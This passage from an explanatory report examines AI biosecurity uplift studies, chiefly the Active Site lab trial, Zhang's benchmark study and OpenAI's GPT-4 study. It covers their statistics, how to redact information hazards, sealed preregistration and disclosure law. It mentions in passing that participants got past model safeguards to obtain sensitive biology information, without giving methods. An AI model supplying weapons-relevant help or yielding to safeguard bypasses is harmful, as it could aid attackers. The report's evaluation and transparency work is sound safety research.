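| Cell culture | Supporting | Per-protocol | 51/64 (79.7%) | 40/64 (62.5%) | 17.2 (1.5 to 31.8) | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) | 0.025 |
| DNA assembly | Supporting | Per-protocol | 12/64 (18.8%) | 14/64 (21.9%) | −3.1 (−17.0 to 10.9) | 0.86 (0.43 to 1.58) | 0.745 |
| Virus production | Supporting | Per-protocol | 13/64 (20.3%) | 9/64 (14.1%) | 6.3 (−7.0 to 19.4) | 1.44 (0.68 to 3.10) | 0.241 |
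| RNA measurement | Supporting | Per-protocol | 8/64 (12.5%) | 5/64 (7.8%) | 4.7 (−6.3 to 15.9) | 1.60 (0.58 to 4.45) | 0.280 |
| Pipetting | Supporting | Per-protocol | 55/64 (85.9%) | 53/64 (82.8%) | 3.1 (−10.1 to 16.3) | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.23) | 0.408 |
| Core tasks, pooled model | Post hoc | Everyone | | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | none |
| "Typical" task, pooled model | Post hoc | Everyone | | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | none |

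### What the primary result rules out

The p-value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI arm would do at least this well about 76% of the time. It is easy to misread as a 76% chance that AI has no effect, which is wrong. The p-value is high because the AI arm did slightly worse and the test was only for improvement.

Four successes in the AI arm and five in the internet arm are too few to show much about whether AI helped. Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. With five successes in the internet arm, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 people in the AI arm had succeeded, a success rate more than two and a half times the internet arm's.

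Hong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a rise in completion from 6.6% to roughly 12%, and 73% power to detect a rise to roughly 17%. So if AI had nearly doubled the completion rate, the trial would probably have missed it.

The intervals are more useful than the p-value because they show which effects are plausible. In absolute terms, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. The team had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, and the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected implied a gain of 15. Both are well above the interval, so the trial is good evidence against gains that large under its conditions.

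However, the results do not rule out the same expectations when they are expressed as ratios. The team's assumptions amounted to a risk ratio of 2.1 and the forecasts to about 2.3, both below the upper limit of 2.62. The two scales give different results because so few people succeeded without AI that even doubling their number would add only a few percentage points. If the tasks had been easier or the trial longer, the same ratio might have produced a much larger absolute difference. Reporting only one of the two measures would leave readers either too reassured or not reassured enough.

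### How to read the cell culture result

The trial's clearest sign of uplift is in cell culture. Whether that result is statistically significant depends on which participants are analyzed and whether the team corrects for testing four secondary outcomes. A Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

| Analysis set | No correction | Corrected for four outcomes |
|---|---|---|
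| Everyone randomised (p = 0.059) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Per-protocol set (p = 0.025) | Significant | Not significant |

Only one of the four combinations gives a significant result. A team that had not fixed its main analysis in advance could have presented that one as its main result.

The AI arm had 11 more successes than the internet arm in both sets. The per-protocol set leaves out 13 people with AI and 12 without it, and only two of those left out of each arm had succeeded at cell culture. Removing so many failures from both arms makes the same difference of 11 successes look like a larger effect.

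Hong and colleagues write that they treated the 25 people outside the per-protocol set as non-completers. The counts also show that this cannot mean they scored all 25 as failing every task, since four of them count as successes in cell culture.

The per-protocol set is useful for estimating what AI does for people who keep attending, but random assignment only makes the arms comparable at the start. If people without AI had become discouraged and left, those who stayed would have been unusually persistent. Similar numbers left each arm here, which is some reassurance, but the kinds of people who left may have differed between arms. Participants could also qualify for the set by completing all five tasks early, so success itself could affect who was in it. The figure to quote is therefore the one for everyone randomised, which the team had chosen as its main analysis.

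The team did not correct for multiple comparisons across the four outcomes because each reflects a distinct laboratory skill, and it considered a correction too conservative. That is reasonable for a reader who only wants to know about cell culture, but less reasonable for someone looking across the four tasks for any sign of uplift.

The registered exploratory outcome, time to success, gives some further support. Over about 53 days, participants with AI averaged 33.3 days without having succeeded at cell culture, compared with 39.3 days for the internet arm, a difference of 6.0 days (95% interval 1.0 to 11.1, p = 0.02). The averages include people who never succeeded, so the difference does not mean that successful participants finished six days sooner with AI.

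The differences in time were under a day and a half, and not significant, for the core tasks as a whole and for each of the other three secondary tasks. Correcting for all five time comparisons would raise the cell culture p-value from 0.025 to about 0.1. The time result is also based on the same successes as the pass rate, so the two are not independent evidence. AI probably did help with cell culture, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the uncorrected p-value, and the trial cannot show how much AI helped.

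### The post-hoc estimates

Because few people succeeded at most tasks, Hong and colleagues later built a statistical model that combined all five. In the model, a person's chance of success depends on the task, their general skill and the effect of AI on that task. They also assumed that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so the model pulls each task's estimate towards the average, especially when there is little data for that task.

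The model is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the data with starting assumptions about which effects are plausible. Its 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect if the model and those assumptions are right. For a hypothetical "typical" task of this kind, it estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (By coincidence, the interval for the primary outcome also ends at 2.62, so readers can easily confuse the two.)

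For the core tasks combined, the observed ratio was 0.79, but the statistical model's estimate is 1.32. The estimate rises above 1 because the statistical model also uses evidence from tasks on which the AI arm did better. Pooling is meant to work this way, but it assumes that if AI helps with one task, it is more likely to help with another. The participants' conversations with the AI models give some reason to doubt this. People got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for DNA assembly the AI models often gave wrong sequences and materials.

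The team labelled this analysis "post hoc" because they chose it after seeing how few people had succeeded. They also had a choice of four models, which they fitted and compared on how well each predicted data left out of the fitting. The chosen model scored −309.0, and a version that did not pool the effects across tasks scored −310.8 (higher is better). That difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the data gave little reason to prefer pooling.

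The team published results from all four models, and the pooled estimates were broadly similar, which makes it less likely that the team chose a model for the result it gave. The estimate of 1.42 would be a sensible starting point for planning the next trial, but it is weak evidence that AI raised success by 42%, since the interval includes no effect and even some reduction in success.

The trial also measured partial progress in two ways. First, the team had registered an intermediate milestone for each task. Excluding the warm-up task, the AI arm did better on three of the four milestones, by 4.9 to 10.9 percentage points, but none of the differences was significant. Second, the team divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. The methods section does not list this second analysis among the planned ones.

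That count is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps are not independent. People reach the later steps of a task by way of the earlier ones, so an arm in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead. A second model allows for this by using only the furthest step each person reached, and it gives probabilities of 81% to 96% that AI helped on each task. The abstract reports these probabilities but not whether the analysis was planned, although it labels the pooled model as post hoc.

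### How people described the trial

The same results sound quite different in different places, even within the paper.

| Where | The primary outcome | Signs of uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "no significant difference" | "a modest performance benefit" |
| Discussion | AI "did not improve" completion | AI "did improve" cell culture |
| Active Site's summary | no "statistically significant advantage" | "a positive trend" |

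The abstract has the most careful wording on the primary outcome, because it describes what the team observed and gives both percentages. Both claims in the discussion are too strong. "Did not improve" presents a failure to detect an effect as a finding that none exists, although the same sentence includes a warning that the low number of successes limits what the trial can show. "Did improve" refers to the time and number of attempts that people needed, but a hurried reader would assume it meant the success rate, which did not differ significantly in the main analysis.

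Active Site's public summary reports both arms' success rates for every task, including DNA assembly, where the AI arm did worse. It also says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is a fair claim about the absolute difference.

The summary's account of the uncertainty is less clear. Right after the primary result of 5% against 7%, it gives the best estimate of uplift for the average novice as between 0.69 and 2.4 times. Most readers would take this as the interval for the primary result, but that interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The narrower range matches the post-hoc model, which the summary does not mention, and makes the trial look considerably more precise than the planned analysis was.

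According to the summary, differences were easier to detect on individual tasks because success rates were "closer to ~50%". This fits the cell culture results, but on three of the five tasks fewer than 20% of each arm succeeded.

Qualifications also tend to disappear as people repeat a result. In their results section, Hong and colleagues write that the pooled model is "likely ruling out" effects above 2.62 times. In the discussion, they drop "likely" and describe the upper limit as "excluding" effects over 2.6 times, and online commentary has since repeated that it rules them out. All three versions say that the limit applies to a typical or average task, so AI could still have a larger effect on a particular task.

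### A fourfold gain and a rate of 17%

In Zhang's study of computer-based biology problems, the same effect sounds much larger as a ratio than as a change in absolute rates. The abstract leads with the finding that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. The results section adds that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which sounds like a modest gain and still left novices wrong most of the time.

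They also don't quite match. Four times 5% is 20%, but the ratio of the two rates is only about 3.5. The 4.16 is probably an odds ratio, since its interval of 2.63 to 6.87 is labelled as one in the results section. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a rate of 18%, which fits "over 17%". If the starting rate is exactly 5%, the interval corresponds to a rate with AI of 12% to 27%.

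An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio only when success is rare. In the Active Site trial, the risk ratio for cell culture was 1.25 but the odds ratio was 1.79. Someone who mistook the odds ratio for a risk ratio would report that AI made people 79% more likely to succeed, when the observed increase was 25%.

The study's design also affects how far the headline figure applies. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered questions from six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between working with AI and without it. This compares each person with themselves, so differences in ability between people don't affect the result. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on longer coding problems, usually one each, and the team randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.

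The six question sets contained 206 questions, but the same ten people gave all the answers, which are therefore much better evidence about those ten than about novices in general. An interval that treated every answer as independent would be too narrow. Zhang's team explains how its analysis of participants' written notes allowed for repeated answers, but not how it calculated the headline interval.

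The overall figure also hides large differences between benchmarks. The text gives scores for both groups on four tasks.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, coding task with the largest gain | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
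| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

AI helped more on the Virology Capabilities Test than on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test when measured by the ratio, but less when measured by the absolute difference. Ratios tend to look most impressive where people without AI score close to zero.

Long-Form Virology was the only benchmark on which the group with AI did not do better. Zhang's team thinks this is because the benchmark gave everyone the key research paper, so participants had to interpret the paper instead of finding it. ABC-Bench also includes a coding task on which neither group scored any points.

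On the other four benchmarks, the group with AI did better, though the text does not give both groups' scores. Every score it gives for people with AI is above 25%, so the overall rate of 17% looks oddly low. The team says it adjusted that rate for variability but does not explain how. The rate may be an estimate for a typical person on a typical question, which can be well below the average score when a few questions are much easier than the rest. Reporting the raw totals would have let readers check this.

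Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for instance, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on that test. Experts given the same time might have done better.

Missing counts also weaken the claim that 89.6% of participants with AI "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. An AI system searched participants' notes for complaints about safeguards, and 89.6% is the share with no such complaint. That share includes anyone who never mentioned safeguards, which is not the same as reporting little difficulty. The same analysis also found AI refusals in the notes of 22% of the comparison group, who were not supposed to be using AI, so its labels may be unreliable.

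The denominator of the 89.6% figure is also unclear. The study had 57 participants, but no group of 57 or fewer could produce all the percentages published alongside this one. They fit counts out of 77, which would make 89.6% equal to 69 of 77. Each of the 77 may be one person's work on one benchmark. Reporting the result as "69/77" would have made the mismatch with the number of participants obvious.

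Accounts of the study for a wider audience differ in what they leave out. Scale AI, which ran the study with several partners, opens its summary with the claim that AI can sometimes approximate years of biology study in hours, but gives no multiplier, success rates or interval. It also says the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, though it names Long-Form Virology, which was the longest task, as an exception.

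*Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post drafted with help from AI models, criticises another newsletter for leading with the 4.16 figure. It cites the rates of 5% and 17% and concludes that absolute competence remains low. Readers do need both rates, but whether 17% is low depends on the comparison. Many of the questions require people to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones, and experts also got most of them wrong. So 17% may not be far below what a specialist would score in half an hour.

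### A model sentence

Many readers will see only one sentence about a study, so that sentence has to identify the participants, the AI access and the comparison, and then give the effect with its interval and main limits. For the primary outcome of the Active Site trial, it could read:

> In a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, 4 of the 77 who had the internet and mid-2025 AI models without safety classifiers completed three core virology-related tasks within eight weeks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (difference −1.4 percentage points, 95% interval −9.9 to 6.9; risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). These results make a gain of much more than 7 percentage points unlikely under these conditions, but they do not rule out that AI doubled a low success rate. The trial did not test experts, newer models or the whole procedure from start to finish.

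## Publishing results while withholding dangerous details

Statistics about a dangerous skill are rarely dangerous to publish. A reader can't learn how to make a virus from the fact that 4 of 77 people completed three tasks. The tasks, scoring rubrics and conversations behind such a figure are harder to share because some of them could help a reader do harm.

Researchers call the risk of harm from spreading true information an information hazard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives three examples: detailed information on how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, on how to carry out critical parts of an attack, and on specific pathogens when that information is not widely known. Even a bare list of tasks can be a hazard, since it shows an attacker which steps experts consider most important.

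### Sorting a report by hazard

A team should make this judgement separately for each part of the report, because most parts of even a sensitive study are harmless.

| Part of the report | Publish? | Reason | Substitute if it must stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample sizes and recruitment | Yes | They show who took part and have no technical content | Broader categories, if details would identify someone |
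| Model versions and safeguard settings | Yes | Readers need to know what the team tested | A label for an unreleased model, with its scores on public benchmarks |
| Outcome scales and pass marks | Nearly always | A score of 8 out of 10 reveals nothing about the task | The pass mark as a share of what trained staff achieve |
| Results for each arm | Yes | A success rate contains no instructions | Scrambled task labels |
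| Analysis code | Yes | It processes scores, not answers | The same code with task names replaced |
| Task texts | Sometimes | They can reveal which steps are critical | A summary and a harmless sample item |
| Scoring rubrics | Rarely | A description of a perfect answer is close to a set of instructions | The number of points, how they combine, and who wrote and checked them |
| Participants' answers | Rarely | The best ones may be usable instructions | The score and length of each answer |
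| Chat logs | Rarely | They may contain dangerous advice and prompts that got past safeguards | Counts of messages, refusals and errors |
| Ways around safeguards | Rarely | Other people could use them on public models | The number of methods tried and the hours spent |

Details that are already online may still be dangerous to publish. OpenAI found more dangerous material on the internet than it had expected, including step-by-step methods, but its training for participants warned that their answers could help an attacker even if every fact came from an open source. A novice may be unable to tell good instructions from bad ones, but could use a rubric written by experts to identify the good ones.

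A good substitute for withheld material keeps what readers need to judge the study, which for a rubric is mainly its structure. OpenAI withheld its rubrics but disclosed their rule on early mistakes, which Walsh criticised. Knowing that rule would not help anyone make a weapon.

Researchers can publish counts in place of much of a chat log. OpenAI searched the conversations for refusal wording and found it in 30 student conversations and three expert ones. It then had GPT-4 classify the same material, and GPT-4 flagged refusals or errors in 28 student responses and 17 expert ones. Both checks suggest that students, who had the standard model, met more refusals. But the two methods roughly agree for students and differ widely for experts, and readers can't find out why without the logs.

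A sample item shows readers roughly how hard the tasks were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* accepts a real item with major parts blacked out if the rest still shows how complex it is. For full credit, the report must also state whether the item is typical. The standard's invented example gives the approximate length of the removed passages and the item's difficulty ranking. A harmless item in the same format is safer to publish, but readers must trust that the real items are equally hard. The team can support the comparison by publishing pilot pass rates for both.

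Scrambled labels are useful when the pattern of results is itself sensitive. OpenAI reported its results by stage, so anyone can see where GPT-4 seemed to help most. A team that considered this information too useful to an attacker could label the tasks A to E in random order. Readers could still confirm that every task was reported, but not tell whether AI had helped at an important stage. If the team kept the same labels in later studies, readers could follow each task from one model to the next.

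Teams may also withhold tasks so they can reuse them. Participants can look up published questions, as a few did in Zhang's study, and developers may train models on them. A report should state this reason separately from hazard, because it no longer applies once the team retires the task.

### Real tasks kept secret, or harmless tasks made public

OpenAI tested people on tasks close to the real threat and kept most of the material secret. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and rubrics. Each task involved a different biological agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. Participants passed a criminal background check, signed a non-disclosure agreement and were trained not to discuss, post or save the material. Expert participants worked at a secure site without their phones.

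OpenAI did publish one task, with an example criterion for three of its scales, and posted raw data. Outsiders can therefore repeat many of the calculations but cannot judge whether a score of 8 reflects a dangerous level of ability.

OpenAI noted that language models write long answers, while people using the internet do not always record every detail they find. Participants with GPT-4 may therefore have scored higher on completeness partly because they wrote more down. A critic could investigate this with the rubric and a sample of answers, but the public does not have them. The 100 people who saw the tasks might have noticed other problems, such as an ambiguous question, but they had agreed not to discuss them.

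An expert from Gryphon graded the answers, a second external expert confirmed the grades, and an AI model checked them again. These checks make careless grading less likely, but they all used Gryphon's rubric, so they could not show whether the rubric measured the right thing.

For security reasons, OpenAI turned off GPT-4's browsing and data analysis tools and limited sessions to five hours. It acknowledged that the tools could have made the model noticeably more useful, so turning them off may have lowered the measured uplift. The time limit probably mattered less, since only two of the 100 participants failed to finish.

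Active Site chose harmless tasks, so Hong and colleagues could publish the criteria for passing each one. Any biologist can judge whether those criteria were reasonable. Readers know that the team cut its virus threshold to a fifth of the original only because the paper could include both numbers.

The advisory board that assessed the risks of publication and authorised it consisted of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security. Hong and colleagues name its members, so readers can look up their expertise and interests, but do not report whether the board asked the team to remove anything. The board's approval is good evidence that the paper was safe to publish, but the board had also advised on the study's design, so its approval is not an independent check of the results.

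Harmless tasks make a trial less realistic. Participants did not have to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The error could go in either direction. A dangerous virus might be harder to make than the harmless one, or AI might help more with the parts of the process that the trial left out. AI models may also answer questions about a harmless virus more freely than about a dangerous one, which would make the measured uplift too high.

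Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to measure this distance. In their worked example, each task gets a rating on 18 features, such as its complexity and the expertise it requires, and a formula turns the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. In the example, a score of 0.78 means an 88% chance that the harmless task is a valid predictor.

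That figure is only an illustration because it rests on assumed values. With the same values, a harmless task with a similarity score of zero would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for validity is also inconsistent. The main text suggests that one task should explain more than 25% of the variation in uplift on others, while the appendix recommends a correlation of at least 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Researchers would also have to run the task of real concern to test the prediction for it, so they could safely validate the method only among harmless tasks.

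Harmless tasks are clearly better for hands-on laboratory work, because the alternative is having novices handle a dangerous pathogen. The choice is harder for written tasks, because the team may want to test knowledge of a particular agent. A team could include one sensitive task among several harmless ones and compare how much AI helps with each kind. If it helped about equally with both, readers would have more reason to trust the harmless, public tasks.

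### Attestation by an independent party

An attestation is a public statement in which an independent party confirms that it has seen the withheld material and says what it found. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to a body such as a government AI security institute, and publish its attestation. A report that does this loses no marks for the omission.

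The standard does not specify what the statement should contain. "We received the full tasks and rubrics" would confirm little more than that the documents exist. A more useful statement would describe what the reviewers read and whether they chose the sample themselves. It would also report whether the tasks matched the registered plan, whether the rubric rewarded the right things, and whether anything withheld would change the study's conclusion. It should disclose who paid the reviewers and whether the developer could block or edit their statement.

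Neither the GPT-4 study nor the Active Site trial includes an attestation of this kind. The passages in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that mention government institutes are invented examples of good reporting, so they are not evidence that anyone has used the method.

### Confidential preregistration

Reviewers who come in after a study ends can check only what the team gives them. If an outside body already holds the study plan, reviewers can compare the plan with what the team did. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a restricted registry in which government AI institutes would hold these plans. They also want the institutes to hold results from many developers, and funders to require researchers to deposit their data in secure repositories. Someone outside a developer could then notice studies it had not published.

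Under the proposal, the institutes would need enough reviewers to avoid delaying studies of models that soon become outdated. An institute that relies on companies for early access to models may also be reluctant to criticise those companies. The public would have to trust a register it could not see, though a public list of the studies' titles and sponsors would reduce that problem.

A developer can get part of the benefit of a new registry by sending its plan to an institute before testing starts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives full credit to a report that states whether the developer did this or registered publicly. In the standard's invented example, a company gives the UK and US institutes five conditions in advance, including novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points, and commits to raising the model's risk level if at least three are met. The report then lists the conditions, because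 a 30-point threshold can be published without revealing dangerous details of the tasks.

The registry remains a proposal, and neither OpenAI nor Active Site reports lodging a plan confidentially with an institute.

### A sealed plan with a public fingerprint

A team can also keep its plan secret at the start and prove later that it has not changed it. To do this, the team publishes a digital fingerprint of the plan at the start, like those the economists' registry lists for uploaded documents.

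1. The team puts everything that must stay fixed into final files, for example one each for the tasks, the rubric and the analysis plan.
2. It adds a long random string to each file and keeps the string secret. Without this step, an outsider could guess the contents. If the only unknown in a file were a pass mark from 0 to 100, 101 attempts would be enough to find it.
3. It runs each file through a standard function such as SHA-256, which produces a code of 64 characters. One capital letter is enough to change it completely: the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
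4. It publishes the codes before the first participant starts, in a registry that dates each entry and keeps old versions.
5. It stores exact copies of the files in at least two secure places. Merely opening and re-saving a document can change the file enough to alter its code.
6. After the study, it gives the files to a reviewer, who recomputes the codes and compares the plan with the report.

Separate files, each with its own code, are important if the team will publish only part of the plan. The team can then publish its analysis plan for anyone to check and show the rubric only to a reviewer. If one code covered everything, nobody could verify a redacted version, because removing a single line would change the code.

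A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed when the fingerprint was published and has not changed since, but not that the plan was good, that the team followed it, or that nobody had already seen the data. As with private registry entries, a team could prepare several plans and reveal only one. Requiring it to declare in one registry entry how many plans it has sealed would make this riskier, though the team could still hide others elsewhere. The team can also refuse to open the file or claim to have lost it. A fingerprint therefore works best when an institute or other reviewer has a copy of the file from the start.

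Neither OpenAI nor Hong and colleagues report sealing a plan in this way. Active Site's public random numbers protect the assignment of participants to arms, not the plan. The method would be easy to adopt, since free software computes the codes in seconds.

### Hazard claims that hide weak results

Withholding dangerous details can also hide a study's flaws. A developer could set tasks so hard that nobody in either arm passes, find no uplift, and cite information hazards when critics ask to see the tasks. A campaigner who wants an alarming result could set trivial tasks, call them dangerous and refuse to publish them. An honest team with a real hazard would give the same reason for withholding its tasks, so critics can't tell from that answer alone whether a study is sound.

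Some omissions have nothing to do with safety. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI models on harmful tasks. By their account, four do not give the number of participants, and four report a non-significant result without the data behind it. Only the GPT-4 study has data available. These gaps may come from haste or habit rather than concealment, but knowing the number of participants would not help an attacker. The GPT-4 study also shows that a developer can release scores while keeping its tasks secret.

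Even the example text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* shows how much a developer can leave out on the grounds that it is hazardous. The fictional developer cites internal tests of 12 threat scenarios that it cannot report in detail, and says they confirmed that a higher risk level was unnecessary. It adds that six government experts agreed with the risk level, but does not specify whether they read the test results or the company's summary of them.

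A redaction log makes this kind of abuse easier to detect. It is a public table that lists each removal the team made, the reason for it, and the name of whoever checked the decision. The example below is for an invented study.

| Removed | Reason | Published instead | Decided by | Checked by | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of five task texts | Hazard: they identify critical steps | Summaries, and the fifth task in full | Study lead | Outside virologist, who read all five | In two years |
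| Rubrics, 11 pages | Hazard: they describe complete answers | Points per task and rules for combining them | Study lead | Same virologist, who read every page | In two years |
| 200 written answers | Hazard and privacy | Score and length of each answer | Study lead | Same virologist, who read 40 chosen at random | None planned |
| Name of the AI model | Commercial: not yet released | "Model X" and its benchmark scores | Company lawyer | Nobody | On release |

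A specific reason for withholding something is easier to challenge than a general one. A biologist could argue that the team should have published two of the rubric's 11 pages, and anyone could object if the log gave hazard as the reason for removing a sample size. The entry "Nobody" shows readers which decision they have only the company's word for. If a developer published several logs, readers could also check whether it withheld more when its results were unwelcome.

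A dishonest team could leave a row out of the log, and a developer could choose a friendly checker. Some entries would be hazardous if they described the missing material too closely, so the team may have to write "one technical step" and leave the details to the checker. But a false log would contain a specific false statement that a later reviewer or a former employee could disprove, unlike a sentence such as "we have omitted sensitive details", which nobody can disprove.

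### What the rules on redaction require

California already requires something close to the first two columns of such a log. *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they must publish a transparency report before deploying such a model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen says a system card can serve as this report.

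The law lets developers redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The public safety ground would cover a hazardous rubric, but the trade secrets ground also allows redactions unrelated to hazard. Readers can at least see from a short public justification which ground the developer is relying on.

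For uplift studies, the law's main gap is that it requires only summaries of risk assessments. A developer that describes a study in two sentences has not redacted the tasks, so it does not have to justify leaving them out. The law also does not cover papers by independent groups such as Active Site.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it give the EU's AI Office their model reports without redactions, unless national security law requires some. They publish a summarised version if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can remove details from it that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

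The EU code therefore gives a regulator more access than the Californian law, but it does not require developers to explain each removal to the public. Under both, a developer can withhold an uplift study's tasks without any outside expert publicly confirming that the reason was sound.

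## Letting others check and repeat a study

Other researchers can check a study's result by reproducing it (running the same analysis on the same data), reanalyzing it (running a different but defensible analysis on the same data) or replicating it (collecting new data on the same question). An outside expert who only agrees that a rubric is too dangerous to publish has not checked the result.

| Check | What it requires | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
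|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The data and the analysis code | Coding errors, mistyped figures, steps left out of the methods section | Flaws in the data or in the choice of analysis |
| Reanalysis | The data and a clear account of how the team collected them | Whether the conclusion depends on the test, the pass mark or whom the team included | Flaws in the data |
| Replication | New participants, the tasks, the scoring rules and the AI system | Whether the result was a fluke of one group of people or one laboratory | Flaws that both studies share, such as a rubric that rewards the wrong thing |

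A study can pass one of these checks and fail another. If people in the internet arm secretly used chatbots at home, rerunning the code would reproduce the published figures exactly, even though those figures would understate uplift.

### Four levels of transparency

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out four levels of transparency and argues that researchers should make stronger causal claims only when others can verify more of their work. At the first level, disclosure, researchers report whether they followed each open-science practice, such as preregistration, and how. At the second, sharing, they also deposit the plan, data and code somewhere accessible and link to them. At the third, verification, an independent party, such as a journal or an auditor, confirms that the code produces the reported results and that the registration was complete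 and dated before data collection. The fourth, repeatability, covers reproduction, reanalysis (which the framework calls "robustness") and replication by independent teams.

The table applies these levels to the two main studies.

| Level | Active Site trial | GPT-4 study |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reports its registrations and the changes to its plan | Explains why the tasks and rubrics are secret, but does not mention preregistration |
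| Sharing | Analysis plan, analysis code and randomisation program are public; the paper names no participant-level dataset | Raw data posted; the report does not mention analysis code |
| Verification | None reported | None reported for the analysis, though a second expert confirmed the grades |
| Repeatability | No independent rerun or replication appears to have been published | No reanalysis of the raw data appears to have been published |

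Active Site registered its analysis plan after the trial had started, so the plan would not fully meet the standard for verification even if an auditor had checked it.

Each of the framework's first three levels builds on the one before, an order that doesn't suit misuse research well. A team might rightly keep its rubric and chat logs from the public but show them to a government institute, which could verify them thoroughly. A strict reader of the framework would rank that study below one that had posted everything without asking anyone to check it.

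### What happens when researchers check published work

*Principles and Guidelines* supports its framework with several large 2026 studies of social and behavioural science. It reports that 74% of the reanalyses in a *Nature* paper by Aczel and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. It does not say how close an estimate had to be to count as a match, and a wider margin would raise the 34% figure.

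For the primary outcome of the Active Site trial, the planned analysis and the post-hoc pooled model gave quite different risk ratios, but neither gave clear evidence of uplift. For cell culture, the risk ratio was almost the same in both analysis sets but statistically significant in only one. Anyone who reanalyses an uplift study should therefore report how far the estimate moved as well as whether the conclusion changed.

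Replications did worse. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, only about half of published claims showed the same pattern in new data, and the new effects were typically less than half the size of the originals. One likely reason is that journals favour striking results, which are often striking partly by luck.

This is a stronger warning about large reported gains than about null results. If the odds ratio of 4.16 that Zhang reports shrank by half on a logarithmic scale, the usual scale for such ratios, it would be about 2.0. AI would then raise novices' accuracy from 5% to about 10%, instead of to over 17%. A null result from a low-powered study could easily change in the other direction, so a replication of the Active Site trial might well find more uplift than the original.

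The framework also cites a finding that, in fields that require authors to share data and code, about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even though the authors knew that others might look at their work. Uplift researchers usually face no such requirement, so there is little reason to expect them to make fewer errors.

According to the framework, success at reproduction, reanalysis and replication is almost uncorrelated across studies. A team therefore can't cite code that reproduces its reported numbers as evidence that a second trial would agree with the first.

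### What outsiders can rerun

Hong and colleagues say that their analysis code comes with instructions for reproducing the analyses. They do not say in their data statement whether participants' individual results are available, so readers have to search the code repository to find out.

Outsiders can reproduce part of the analysis without individual results. The counts of successes in each arm are enough to recalculate the p-values and risk ratios for every task, and to rerun two of the team's four Bayesian models, which use only those counts. The team's main model also estimates each person's general skill, so it requires a record of which tasks each person passed. The analyses of time to success and of progress through the 22 steps also require individual records.

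A small file with one row for each of the 153 participants would fill most of this gap. Each row could give the participant's arm, whether they passed each of the five tasks and whether they were in the per-protocol set. Anyone could then check the primary outcome, all the secondary outcomes and probably the main pooled model.

*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to publish a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. Hong and colleagues give the address of their repository but no commit hash, so a reader who gets a different result may not know whether the code has changed since publication.

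OpenAI, by contrast, says in its report that the raw data are in the appendix, which ends with a heading for data downloads, but the report does not describe the variables in the files. To settle the dispute over total accuracy, researchers would need files with one row for each of the 500 answers (100 people did five tasks each), showing the score, the participant's arm and whether the participant was an expert or a student.

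Marcus based his criticism on the published averages and the footnote, and he quoted a colleague's guess about what a fuller analysis would find. Anyone could have used those 500 rows to calculate a p-value in an afternoon instead of relying on a guess. More than two and a half years later, nobody seems to have published one. Posting data lets others check a study, but someone still has to want to do it, and reanalysing a study of an old model earns little credit.

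Even complete scores would leave some questions unanswered. Walsh discusses a 2024 RAND study in which teams planned biological attacks and no team, with or without a chatbot, produced a plan likely to succeed. He suggests comparing the plans to find out why they fell short. This reanalysis would be useful, but it would require the texts of the plans, which are the most hazardous part of the record.

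### Obstacles to sharing and repeating

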